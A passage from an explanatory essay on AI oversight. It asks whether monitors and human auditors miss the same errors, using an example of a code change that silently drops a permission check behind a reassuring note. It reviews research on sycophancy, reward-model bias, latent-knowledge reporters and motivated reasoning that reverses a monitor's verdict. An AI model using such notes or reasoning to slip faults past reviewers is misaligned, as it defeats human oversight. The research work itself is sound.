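Participants' own accounts suggest that many accepted wrong answers because they took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One, having found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. An engineer could do the same when reviewing the invoice change. She confirms that the tests pass, that a dozen other parts of the codebase use the helper and that customers can download their invoices. Each result makes her more confident in the change, but none of them concerns the missing permission check.

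Inability still did much of the damage. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer, and many would have taken a long time to research. Lack of effort looks like a smaller factor. The second wave of participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, but those without the list were right 74% of the time in both waves. (The instructions changed between waves too, so this isn't a clean test of the bonus.)

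Both main groups saw GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from seeing it. The extended version describes the nearest comparison, a separate group of ten people who did the research without AI help. They averaged 73%, almost the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

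Two reviewers with the same average score could differ greatly in how useful their audits are. Someone who starts from the model's answer and usually keeps it will repeat most of its mistakes, while someone who works alone may make mostly different ones. It's unclear whether that happened here, because the reported scores don't show how this group did on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. The group was also very small, and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random.

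The paper limits its conclusions because the judges were laypeople, the questions were hard for them, and the two kinds of help were simple. More demanding formats may work better. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that debate between AI systems made human judges more accurate about COVID-19 claims, by up to 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptical judges who initially misjudged the claims. A good counterargument can evidently change people's judgments despite their prior beliefs, at least when the procedure supplies one.

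### Familiar-looking code

None of these experiments involved code or tested whether an error is harder to notice in a familiar form, so applying them to the invoice change relies partly on analogy. A reassuring note is much like the explanations people saw in these studies, and it could plausibly affect an engineer who can't easily check the claim. A standard caching pattern makes no claim for her to doubt, but it may make her stop reading early, which is closer to inattention than persuasion.

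People miss faults in code even when no one is persuading them, as the students who checked the railway programs did. That experiment didn't test whether faults are harder to see in familiar code.

A direct test would show engineers four versions of code with the same missing permission check, written in the codebase's usual style or an unusual one, each with and without the note. If the note raised the miss rate in both styles, persuasion would explain it. If the usual style raised the miss rate and engineers also spent less time on those lines, inattention would be the better explanation. If they read closely but missed the error equally often in all four versions, they probably lacked the knowledge to see it. The engineers would have to know the codebase well, because hired participants may not recognize its usual style.

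### When confidence and detail are good evidence

One could reasonably object that relying on confidence and detail is not a weakness. Confident, detailed answers may be right more often than hesitant, vague ones, and a reviewer who can't check everything would be foolish to ignore that. On this view, people in these experiments were using a sensible rule that the researchers had deliberately made unreliable.

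Several results support the objection. ChatGPT's explanations raised people's overall accuracy from 59% to 74% and took less than half as long to read as the Wikipedia passages. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people would have done better if they had trusted the model more. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose stated certainty matched the probability it assigned internally to its answer, by keeping only the responses where the two matched. With those responses, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, but an auditor can sometimes reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

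People sometimes ignore reliable cues and trust misleading ones. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, texts in complex language contained fewer factual errors, but crowdworkers' error estimates hardly changed with complexity. Their estimates did change with tone, which misled them about the cautious texts. Steyvers and colleagues set length and stated certainty by instruction, so their experiment can't show how well either cue tracks correctness in ordinary use. It does show that people keep trusting these cues when they are no longer informative, a situation that optimization for acceptance could create.

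Even without any optimization, a cue that is useful in general can be useless in an audit. Suppose that 90% of changes with confident notes are correct, compared with 60% of those with hesitant notes. An engineer who reviews every change is right to be more suspicious of the hesitant ones. But if the monitor has already rejected all of those, every change she sees has a confident note, and the tone can't help her find the one in ten that is wrong. She has to check something else, such as whether one customer can open another customer's invoice.

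## How a monitor could learn human blind spots

If a reassuring note can sway the people who label training data, a monitor trained on their choices could learn to be swayed by it too. The premise about monitors includes the causal claim that they respond to the same features as people because training on human approval taught them to. That claim could be false even if monitors and people share the same weakness, because a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone rates its answers, and it could learn the weakness from that writing.

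### What a reward model learns from biased choices

Training a reward model reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$ for each pair in which the labeler picked $a$ over $b$. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores $a$ two points above $b$, and 2.13 if it scores $a$ two points below. When many people judge the same pair and a share $p$ of them pick $a$, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,b)) = p$, so the model learns the gap in scores that reproduces the split in people's choices.

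Now suppose that people choose partly by quality, $q$, and partly by an acceptance cue, $c$, such as a reassuring note. The number $\beta$ is the weight they give the cue:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(q(a) - q(b) + \beta\,[c(a) - c(b)]\big).$$

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when $r = q + \beta c$, up to a constant that cancels out of every comparison. The reward model then gives the cue the same weight, $\beta$, that people did.

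Suppose labelers compare two versions of the invoice change. The safe one keeps the permission check, while the unsafe one drops it and adds a reassuring note. The safe version is 1 point better in quality, but the note raises labelers' rating of the unsafe one by $\beta = 1.5$ points. If labelers ignored the note, 73% would pick the safe version. With the note's effect included, the safe version's advantage is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and only 38% pick it. A reward model trained on their choices scores the unsafe version half a point higher.

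Collecting more labels makes this worse because it reduces random variation but not bias. If ten people compare the two versions, there is a 13% chance that most of them happen to pick the safe one, but with a thousand people there is practically no chance.

Careless labeling is a different problem. Suppose that one labeler in five picks a version at random without reading either:

| Labelers | Pick the safe version if the note has no effect | Pick the safe version if $\beta = 1.5$ |
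|---|---|---|
| All read carefully | 73% (score gap +1.00) | 38% (score gap −0.50) |
| One in five picks at random | 68% (score gap +0.78) | 40% (score gap −0.40) |

Random picks narrow the gap between the versions' scores, but they don't change which version scores higher. A developer can compensate by collecting more labels.

Differences between labelers also partly cancel out. If reassuring notes persuade some labelers and put others off, the average effect may be close to zero. The bias that remains is the part labelers have in common, which is also the part an engineer who never met them is most likely to share.

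The developer can't subtract $\beta$ afterwards, because the choices reveal only the sum $q + \beta c$. To separate the two terms, the developer needs some other measure of which change is correct.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out a general version of this condition. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. Agreement is an acceptance cue in such cases. For a prompt $x$ that contains a user's mistake, they pair each response that agrees with the mistake with each response that corrects it, and average the log-odds that people pick the agreeing one:

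$$B(x) = E\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing over correcting})}{1 - P(\text{agreeing over correcting})}\right].$$

If people's choices fit the form the reward model assumes, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the reward still favours agreement on average when $B(x)$ is positive and large enough compared with the error. In the notation above, the reward favours agreement when $\beta$ is larger than the average quality advantage of the corrections.

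Corrections can get the higher average score even when people pick the agreeing response most of the time. Suppose the agreeing response beats nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that the agreeing response beats it only 1% of the time. The agreeing response wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet $B(x)$ is about −0.09, which means the corrections score higher on average. A few strong preferences against obvious errors can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement, but labelers don't have such strong preferences when the errors are subtle.

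### Reporting the truth and predicting what people believe

A monitor could also learn human mistakes by learning to predict people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the security camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If a thief tampers with the camera, the predicting part has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, but a person watching the video sees a diamond that looks safe.

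The reporter could work in two ways. A "direct translator" would translate the predicting part's conclusions into human terms and answer that the diamond is gone. A "human simulator" would work out what a person would conclude from the video and answer that the diamond is safe. Both give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened.

Training on human labels can't reliably produce the direct translator, the monitor that reports the truth. Suppose people label 1,000 code changes and wrongly approve 20 unsafe ones. The direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels, so training favours a monitor that predicts the labelers' verdicts and matches all 1,000. If the developer removes those 20 changes, both monitors match all the remaining labels and training could produce either. Christiano and colleagues set human mistakes aside for most of their analysis and concentrate on this tie,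 which is enough to cause the problem even when the labels are correct.

More labels from the same people don't help a developer choose between the two monitors, because the monitors differ only on changes that those people would mislabel. The developer needs correct labels for the cases that fool the usual labelers. For code, planting faults can provide some of these labels. Christiano and colleagues are mostly concerned with more capable systems, whose actions nobody can check.

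Later attempts to favour the truthful reporter by other means have run into counterexamples. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator bases its answers only on what people can see, so they shouldn't change when only hidden facts do. But a reporter could satisfy the rule by picking at random among the explanations that fit the visible evidence, which would make its answers more varied without making them true.

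For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training several reporters with different methods and data, including a small set of extremely careful labels, and treating an action as a problem if any reporter flags tampering. A reporter that merely predicts human judgments is unlikely to give a warning that people wouldn't have given. Applying the same rule to monitors would cause more false alarms.

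Present-day monitors may not fit either description. A reward model that adds a point for a reassuring note has learned a shortcut rather than predicting what a labeler would believe about the permission check. It still accepts the invoice change, so the argument about human audits doesn't require a monitor that simulates people.

### How large the bias is in real preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the first detailed measurements in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness. They asked GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, then fitted a formula much like the one above, with a separate weight for each feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter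 reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.24, far below the 1.5 in the invoice example.

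A $\beta$ that small rarely matters when one answer is visibly better. But a labeler who doesn't notice the missing permission check sees no difference in quality between the two versions, so even a slight preference for the reassuring note decides which one she picks. Small biases therefore influence labelers' choices most when the errors are hardest to see.

Agreeing with the user is often appropriate, which makes these results harder to interpret. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to separate valid user claims from invalid ones. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where users compare models), and only 1.5 in Community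 Alignment (a dataset with annotators from five countries).

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the difference was over 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So $\beta$ depends on who is choosing and what the developer asks them to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding agreement with valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward, even if the labelers made no mistakes.

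Reward models sometimes score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, then generated 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored all of them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Correction scored higher for the rest, so as monitors these models would be right more often than not, but they would still fail often enough to matter to a company that relies on their scores.

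### When reward models exaggerate a cue

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared models with people directly. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions in each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models trained on a single collection of preference data also judged the pairs, as did three models that were only prompted to act as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

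Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. A strong reward model's choices tended to favor the features (average correlation +0.36), while people's choices mildly disfavored them (−0.12).

The training data contained some of the same biases in a weaker form. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that models amplify these slight imbalances.

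This could happen even without human bias. Suppose people choose purely on quality, but better answers also tend to be longer. A reward model that measures quality poorly but length well will use length as a proxy for quality, so it ends up with a positive $\beta$ although the people who trained it had none.

A bias that arises this way is less of a problem for a human audit because the auditor doesn't share it. If a monitor approves a vague answer because it sounds comprehensive, a person who dislikes vague answers may well catch the error. People and reward models differed most on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed on more than half of the pairs. They differed least on list formatting, which both favored. A person auditing one of these reward models is therefore more likely to miss the same errors when they are neatly formatted than when they are vague. This is an inference from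 preferences, though, since the study didn't measure whether anyone caught an error.

To try to remove the biases, the researchers also rewrote rejected answers to add one of the features and trained the reward models to keep ranking them below the preferred answers. Disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but for sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers less often than people did. A developer can evidently change a reward model's $\beta$ with suitable examples, but needs to know which cue to target and whether the model favors it too much or too little.

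### The rival explanation: pretraining

A model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. People who write online defer to confident experts, flatter each other and mistake tidy explanations for good ones. A model could learn these habits from their writing and bring them to its work as a monitor, even if it is never trained on human ratings.

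In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested where models get cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests by imitating example answers. They repeated this with three random seeds and measured 32 biases in the resulting models.

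Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1, where a higher score means tighter and better separated groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so pretraining explains the pattern better than instruction data does, but it doesn't explain most of it. Grouping by pretrained model also scored higher for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

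The biases "planted" in pretraining weren't necessarily visible before instruction tuning. On a test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgments of an argument's logic, the pretrained T5 and OLMo models both scored close to zero. After their original instruction tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction-tuning datasets, most of the T5 versions stayed positive and most of the OLMo versions stayed negative. Pretraining seems to have influenced the bias's direction, while instruction tuning made it visible.

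These results don't establish where a monitor's weaknesses come from, because the experiment didn't include preference training (RLHF or a related method that learns from choices between answers). Also, few of the biases closely match the cues that lead a reviewer to accept code.

If pretraining turns out to be the main source of the blind spots, the causal claim about approval is wrong, but human audits are no safer. A monitor that learned from human writing to trust reassuring notes would accept the invoice change just as readily as one that learned to do so from ratings. Monitors never trained on human ratings would have the same problem.

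### Testing the same model at each stage

To separate the two explanations, researchers can give the same test to one model after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after preference training. If the weakness comes from training on human approval, it should appear or grow after preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for sycophancy, using three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage.

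They used three tests. One measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, another how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and the third how often it spared the user's feelings in personal advice, for example by avoiding clear guidance. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

| Test | Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
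| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Spares the user's feelings | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
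| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but the net rise across all nine was only about a quarter of a point. The largest changes came earlier, between pretraining and the end of instruction tuning, when the scores for sparing the user's feelings rose by 27 to 35 points, while models became less likely to abandon correct answers.

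This is strong evidence against the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in these models. It is compatible with a mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which preference training increases sycophancy where the learned reward favours agreement and reduces it where the reward favours correction. If the reward favours agreement in some cases and correction in others, training could increase or decrease sycophancy overall. In their experiment, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned version.

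Human approval may also have influenced these models before their own preference training. More capable models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote a sizable portion of the instruction data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. A model that imitates an approval-trained assistant's answers could pick up its habits during instruction tuning, and the test would count those habits as unrelated to preference training.

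The other gap is that the experiment measured what models write, whereas a monitor judges what another model has written. A closer test would show each copy of a model the same faulty code changes, with and without a reassuring note, and count how many it accepts. If the note raised that number by a similar amount in every copy, that would point to pretraining. If the effect appeared only after preference training, approval would be the likelier cause. Pretrained models often give malformed answers, so researchers would need to compare the probabilities the models assign to "accept" and "reject" instead of reading their replies. Ideally, researchers would also use instruction data that no approval-trained model had written.

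Even a clear result for chat models wouldn't settle the question for reward models, which learn from people's choices how to score outputs.

### Monitors that learn from prompts or verified labels

A monitor made only by prompting a chat model gets no new training on approval, but it keeps whatever biases the model already has, and these can be large. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, prompted judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The study can't show which stage of training caused this bias.

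A monitor's prompt can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for 20 likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small model against judges whose scoring guides either emphasized or suppressed those values. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, while randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The effect is modest given that the researchers looked for the worst cases, but it shows that a scoring guide can lead a judge to reward the wrong behaviour even when no human has rated an answer. A monitor is less open to this bias when it has to decide whether a code change removes a permission check than when it has to decide whether the change is helpful.

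Training on verified labels can prevent a monitor from relying on the cue. Suppose a developer takes a set of code changes, removes the permission check from half of them, and attaches reassuring notes to good and bad changes equally often. The notes then do not predict the label. A monitor that gives them weight will have a higher loss, so training pushes $\beta$ towards zero, even if pretraining left it positive. But if none of the training examples have notes, the labels do not correct that bias. If good changes have confident notes more often than bad ones, the monitor learns to trust confidence because confidence predicted correctness in the training data.

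Training on verified results doesn't reliably reduce sycophancy either. OLMo 3's rate of siding with the user's opinion rose most, from 81.8% to 93.5%, in the final training stage, which followed preference training and rewarded verifiably correct results. The experiment doesn't show why the rate rose, and because that stage trained a chat model to answer questions, the result is weak evidence about a classifier trained on planted faults.

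Verification also depends on what the checks cover. Shapira and colleagues note that if a reward based on tests or a proof checker still favours bad outputs, the checks are at fault. A monitor trained to predict whether changes pass the billing site's visible tests would learn to accept the invoice change, and this blind spot would come from the people who wrote the tests.

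## Whether the same justifications persuade people and models

Part of the second premise is that a justification that persuades people tends to persuade the monitor too. Researchers can test this directly, however the monitor acquired its habits. In a good test, they show the same outputs to people and models, with and without the justification, and measure how much more willing each group is to accept the outputs when the justification is included.

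### Arguments for right and wrong answers

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from two tests of common sense, Social IQA (social situations) and CommonsenseQA (everyday facts). For each question they kept the correct answer and one random wrong answer, giving 200 question-answer pairs. GPT-4o then wrote a short argument for each answer and another against it.

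Raters scored how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The researchers compared these with 1,000 ratings from an earlier study, in which people saw no arguments. Seventeen models rated the same answers with and without arguments, for another 13,600 ratings. Since models can favour their own text, the researchers reported results for OpenAI's eight models separately from the other nine.

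This is how the average ratings changed when raters saw only the supporting argument:

| Raters | Test | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Gap narrowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Social IQA | +0.47 | −0.26 | 0.73 |
| | CommonsenseQA | +0.45 | −0.44 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI models | Social IQA | +0.88 | +0.26 | 0.62 |
| | CommonsenseQA | +1.03 | +0.25 | 0.78 |
| Other models | Social IQA | +0.82 | +0.42 | 0.40 |
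| | CommonsenseQA | +0.92 | +0.31 | 0.61 |

The arguments made wrong answers look more plausible to both people and models, and the effect on models was about twice as large. It was only slightly larger for OpenAI's models than for the others, so a bias toward their own company's writing can't explain most of it.

People and models differed on correct answers. After reading an argument for a correct answer, models rated it higher and people rated it lower. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers may conclude that it is only plausible. Another possible explanation is that the people in the earlier study, who rated the answers without arguments, used the scale a little differently.

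The last column of the table combines the two changes. It gives the amount by which the argument closed the gap between correct and wrong answers, and on both tests people's gap closed more than either group of models' did. So the models were easier to talk into a wrong answer, but people lost slightly more of their ability to tell right from wrong. (Correct answers started near the top of the scale and had less room to rise, which accounts for some of the narrowing among the models.)

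Adding the opposing argument reversed most of the effect. When people saw both arguments, their ratings of wrong answers ended up within 0.2 points of where they had started, and the models' ratings ended up 0.16 to 0.30 points higher than where they had started. However, both people and models became less sure of the correct answers. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who read ChatGPT's arguments for both sides of a claim similarly caught more errors but raised more false alarms.

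The length of an argument made almost no difference to either group. Steyvers and colleagues had found that people trusted longer explanations more, but they compared explanations of very different lengths. GPT-4o's arguments may have been too similar in length for an effect to show.

### Why a shared shift is not a shared miss

The averages in these results support the premise, but they don't show that people and models would accept the same wrong answers. The value of a human audit depends on whether they would.

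Suppose a reassuring note makes an engineer and a monitor each miss 40 out of 100 unsafe code changes instead of 20. The note has affected both equally, but the engineer could still catch anywhere from none to all 40 of the changes the monitor missed, depending on how many of the same changes both missed.

The experiment by Palta and colleagues could help narrow this range, because people and models rated the same 100 wrong answers. The published analysis concentrates on averages, but the data are public, so someone could check whether the answers that gained the most in people's ratings also gained the most in models' ratings. The estimate would be rough, since only five people rated each answer in each condition.

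People and models rated the answers rather than accepting or rejecting them. With a supporting argument, people's average rating for wrong answers rose to about 2.8, still below 3, which the scale defines as "plausible". The models' averages rose to between 3.1 and 3.3. If a reviewer had to accept or reject each answer, a half-point shift might change many decisions or hardly any, depending on how many answers were near the cutoff for acceptance.

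### Reasoning that changes a monitor's verdict

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that a justification could reverse a monitor's verdict. The paper studied motivated reasoning, which works towards a conclusion already favoured and plays down whatever counts against it. Howe and Carroll trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, to behave in a certain way, then gave it written rules that required the opposite. In one setting, the training rewarded choosing a smaller payoff now, while the rules called for a larger one later. As training went on, the model broke the rules more often, and its visible reasoning increasingly reinterpreted the rules to fit what it was doing.

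The monitor was a copy of the same model without the extra training. It read the rules and the final answer and judged whether the answer followed the rules, once with the reasoning and once without it. Howe and Carroll counted the violations that the monitor caught from the answer alone but approved when it also read the reasoning. That number rose during training in all five settings. In the invoice example, the monitor would notice the missing permission check in the code, then drop its objection after reading the agent's account of why the change is fine.

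The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning became more persuasive. Later versions of the model broke the rules more often, so the monitor had more violations to get wrong, which alone could have raised the count. The count also leaves out violations that the monitor caught only because it had read the reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning did more harm than good overall. Each experiment ran only once, with no estimate of how much the numbers would vary.

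Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger and more capable Google model, faced the same growing number of violations, but the reasoning misled it on only 0 to 2 of about 60 test cases at every stage of training. More violations therefore didn't produce more of these reversals unless the monitor was also easy to persuade.

The study provides much less evidence about people. To check whether Gemini could recognize motivated reasoning, one of the two researchers rated 50 examples on the five-point scale Gemini had used. The scores matched exactly in 27 cases, were within one point in 46, and were at opposite ends of the scale in one.

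That is good agreement, but this researcher had helped design the experiment and knew what to look for. All 50 examples also came from one setting at one stage of training, and the researcher rated the quality of the reasoning rather than deciding whether to approve the answer. The experiment does not show whether an engineer reading the same material on an ordinary working day would have agreed with the large monitor or the small one.

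Howe and Carroll point out that companies often use small models as monitors because they are cheap and fast. Even if a small model is set up to pass difficult cases to a larger one, it won't pass on a case when the reasoning has persuaded it, because it doesn't classify that case as difficult. It approves the answer without the larger model reviewing it.

### Ordinary explanations are enough

Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, so newer models might not share its weakness. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Each model judged answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. The researchers varied the explanation given with each answer but kept the image and the answer the same. Of the 180 answers in the main test, 96 were wrong.

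As with the people who reviewed ChatGPT's verdicts, one can treat rejected wrong answers as errors caught and rejected correct answers as false alarms. Averaged over the 14 models:

| What the model saw with the answer | Errors caught | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | 19.1 points |
| A plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 17.1 points |
| The reasoning that led to the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% | 16.9 points |
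| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 17.3 points |

A plain explanation cut the share of errors that models caught by about 13 percentage points, and ChatGPT's explanations cut the share that people caught by 14. The tasks were so different that the similarity of these figures is probably a coincidence, but in both studies an explanation made reviewers more willing to accept what they were reviewing, whether it was right or wrong. People still became better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas the models showed no clear change.

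A company could easily overlook this effect because the models' overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The drop was small because the models also accepted more correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they missed rose from 58% to about 70%. When an explanation was attached, the models accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

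Cai and colleagues also tested which features of the explanations mattered, and found that the models were persuaded by text that supported the particular answer they were judging. Generic filler that could have accompanied any answer made the models slightly stricter, and reasoning borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. Arguments written to be persuasive worked no better than plain explanations. If the same holds for code, the invoice note is dangerous mainly because it claims that access control is unaffected, and its confident tone matters less.

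### Errors that people and models both overlook

All the judges in that experiment were models. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave the same flawed explanations to people and models. The explanations defended moral judgments about a scene shown in a picture and a short text. The researchers started with sound explanations and edited some to leave out a necessary step, contradict themselves or invent a detail. Each of 800 people read one explanation and answered whether it contained a factual or logical error.

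People flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 16% of the sound explanations. Models given the same task caught contradictions and inventions with high accuracy but were far less reliable on omissions. Omissions were also the most common flaw in six models' unedited explanations.

When both reviewers find the same kind of error hard to catch, their misses overlap, as with the well-justified errors in the earlier two-group example. The invoice change is also an omission, though from code rather than from an argument. Any careful reader can see a contradiction, but noticing an omission requires knowing what should have been there.

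This makes the finding weaker evidence of shared susceptibility. People and models may both overlook omissions because omissions are hard to see, even when nothing persuades them that all is well. Park and colleagues did find that confident wording lowered people's odds of spotting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, which would reduce an even chance of noticing it to 38%. Confident wording hardly changed how much people agreed with the judgment or said they trusted the system, so asking reviewers what they think of an output wouldn't reveal that they had become less careful.

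Other studies have looked at whether people and models get the same questions wrong when nobody argues for an answer. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared students' and models' wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, even small ones chose the students' most popular wrong answer more than half the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among three wrong options. The likelihood that one 14-billion-parameter model assigned to each wrong option had a moderate correlation of 0.365 with how often students chose it, which accounts for about 13% of the variation. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem sometimes made both people and models more accurate, or both less accurate.

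People and models share some misconceptions about particular questions before anyone tries to persuade them. In an audit, these misconceptions, like a shared weakness for reassuring notes, would make the engineer less likely to catch what the monitor missed, but hiding the notes wouldn't help with them.

### Where people and models part ways

People and models can also disagree sharply. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 people with experience writing AI papers compared literature reviews on topics they knew. They saw two drafts at a time and weren't told whether a person or an AI system had written them. Human drafts ranked first on all five criteria. When a human draft was compared with an AI draft on overall usefulness, the AI draft won 208 of the 904 comparisons that had a clear winner.

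The researchers then had the model Qwen3-235B judge 500 of the experts' comparisons. It ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten for overall usefulness.

Nearly all of this apparent disagreement with the experts' taste was about the human drafts. Without them, the published ratings put the nine AI systems in the same order for the model as for the experts, except that two pairs of neighbours swap places. A human auditor who backs up an AI monitor usually reviews AI-written work, so the two might have similar preferences there. The model and the experts can still often disagree about individual drafts, even when their overall rankings are similar. The model's choice matched the experts' in about 61% of comparisons, counting half a match whenever the experts hadn't picked a winner.

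Besides differences in taste, another cause may be that the experts could look up the papers a draft cited, while the model had only the two drafts and a short prompt. A model that can't check a citation has to judge the draft by how well it reads, and AI systems write fluently.

Models had already shown a preference for AI-written text in simpler choices. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between items such as products and academic papers, with one description written by a person and the other by a model. Human research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing the source, and the researchers counted a model as biased only if it preferred AI-written text more strongly than the assistants did. For products and papers, the models mostly favoured the AI-written version. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed those results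 and found no detectable preference for a model's own writing beyond the preference for AI-written text in general. If that is right, a company can't avoid the bias by buying its monitor and its coding agent from different developers.

Models may also ignore features that people find convincing. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models two web passages that disagreed about a question, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which one each model's answer followed. Adding scientific references to a passage, or making its tone more neutral or more confident, generally didn't make models more likely to follow it, and sometimes made them less likely to. Making the passage more obviously relevant to the question did help.

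Earlier research on how people judge websites found that they do pay attention to references and tone. But those people didn't read the same passages as the models, so the comparison is indirect. The models, which include Llama 2 and GPT-4, are also several generations old. Wan and colleagues also found that models' ratings of how convincing a passage was barely predicted which passage they would follow, which is another reason to be cautious about experiments that rely on models' ratings, including the one on common sense.

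A source's authority can sway people and models in opposite directions. Guan (*Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, 2026) used profound-sounding but meaningless New Age statements from an earlier experiment, in which people had found them more credible coming from a scientist (4.34 out of 7) than from a spiritual leader (3.69). Guan tested six current and older models with two kinds of prompt each. They rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of the twelve combinations and gave equal ratings in the rest. When Guan rewrote the statements in physics vocabulary, the models rated the scientist higher in ten of the twelve.

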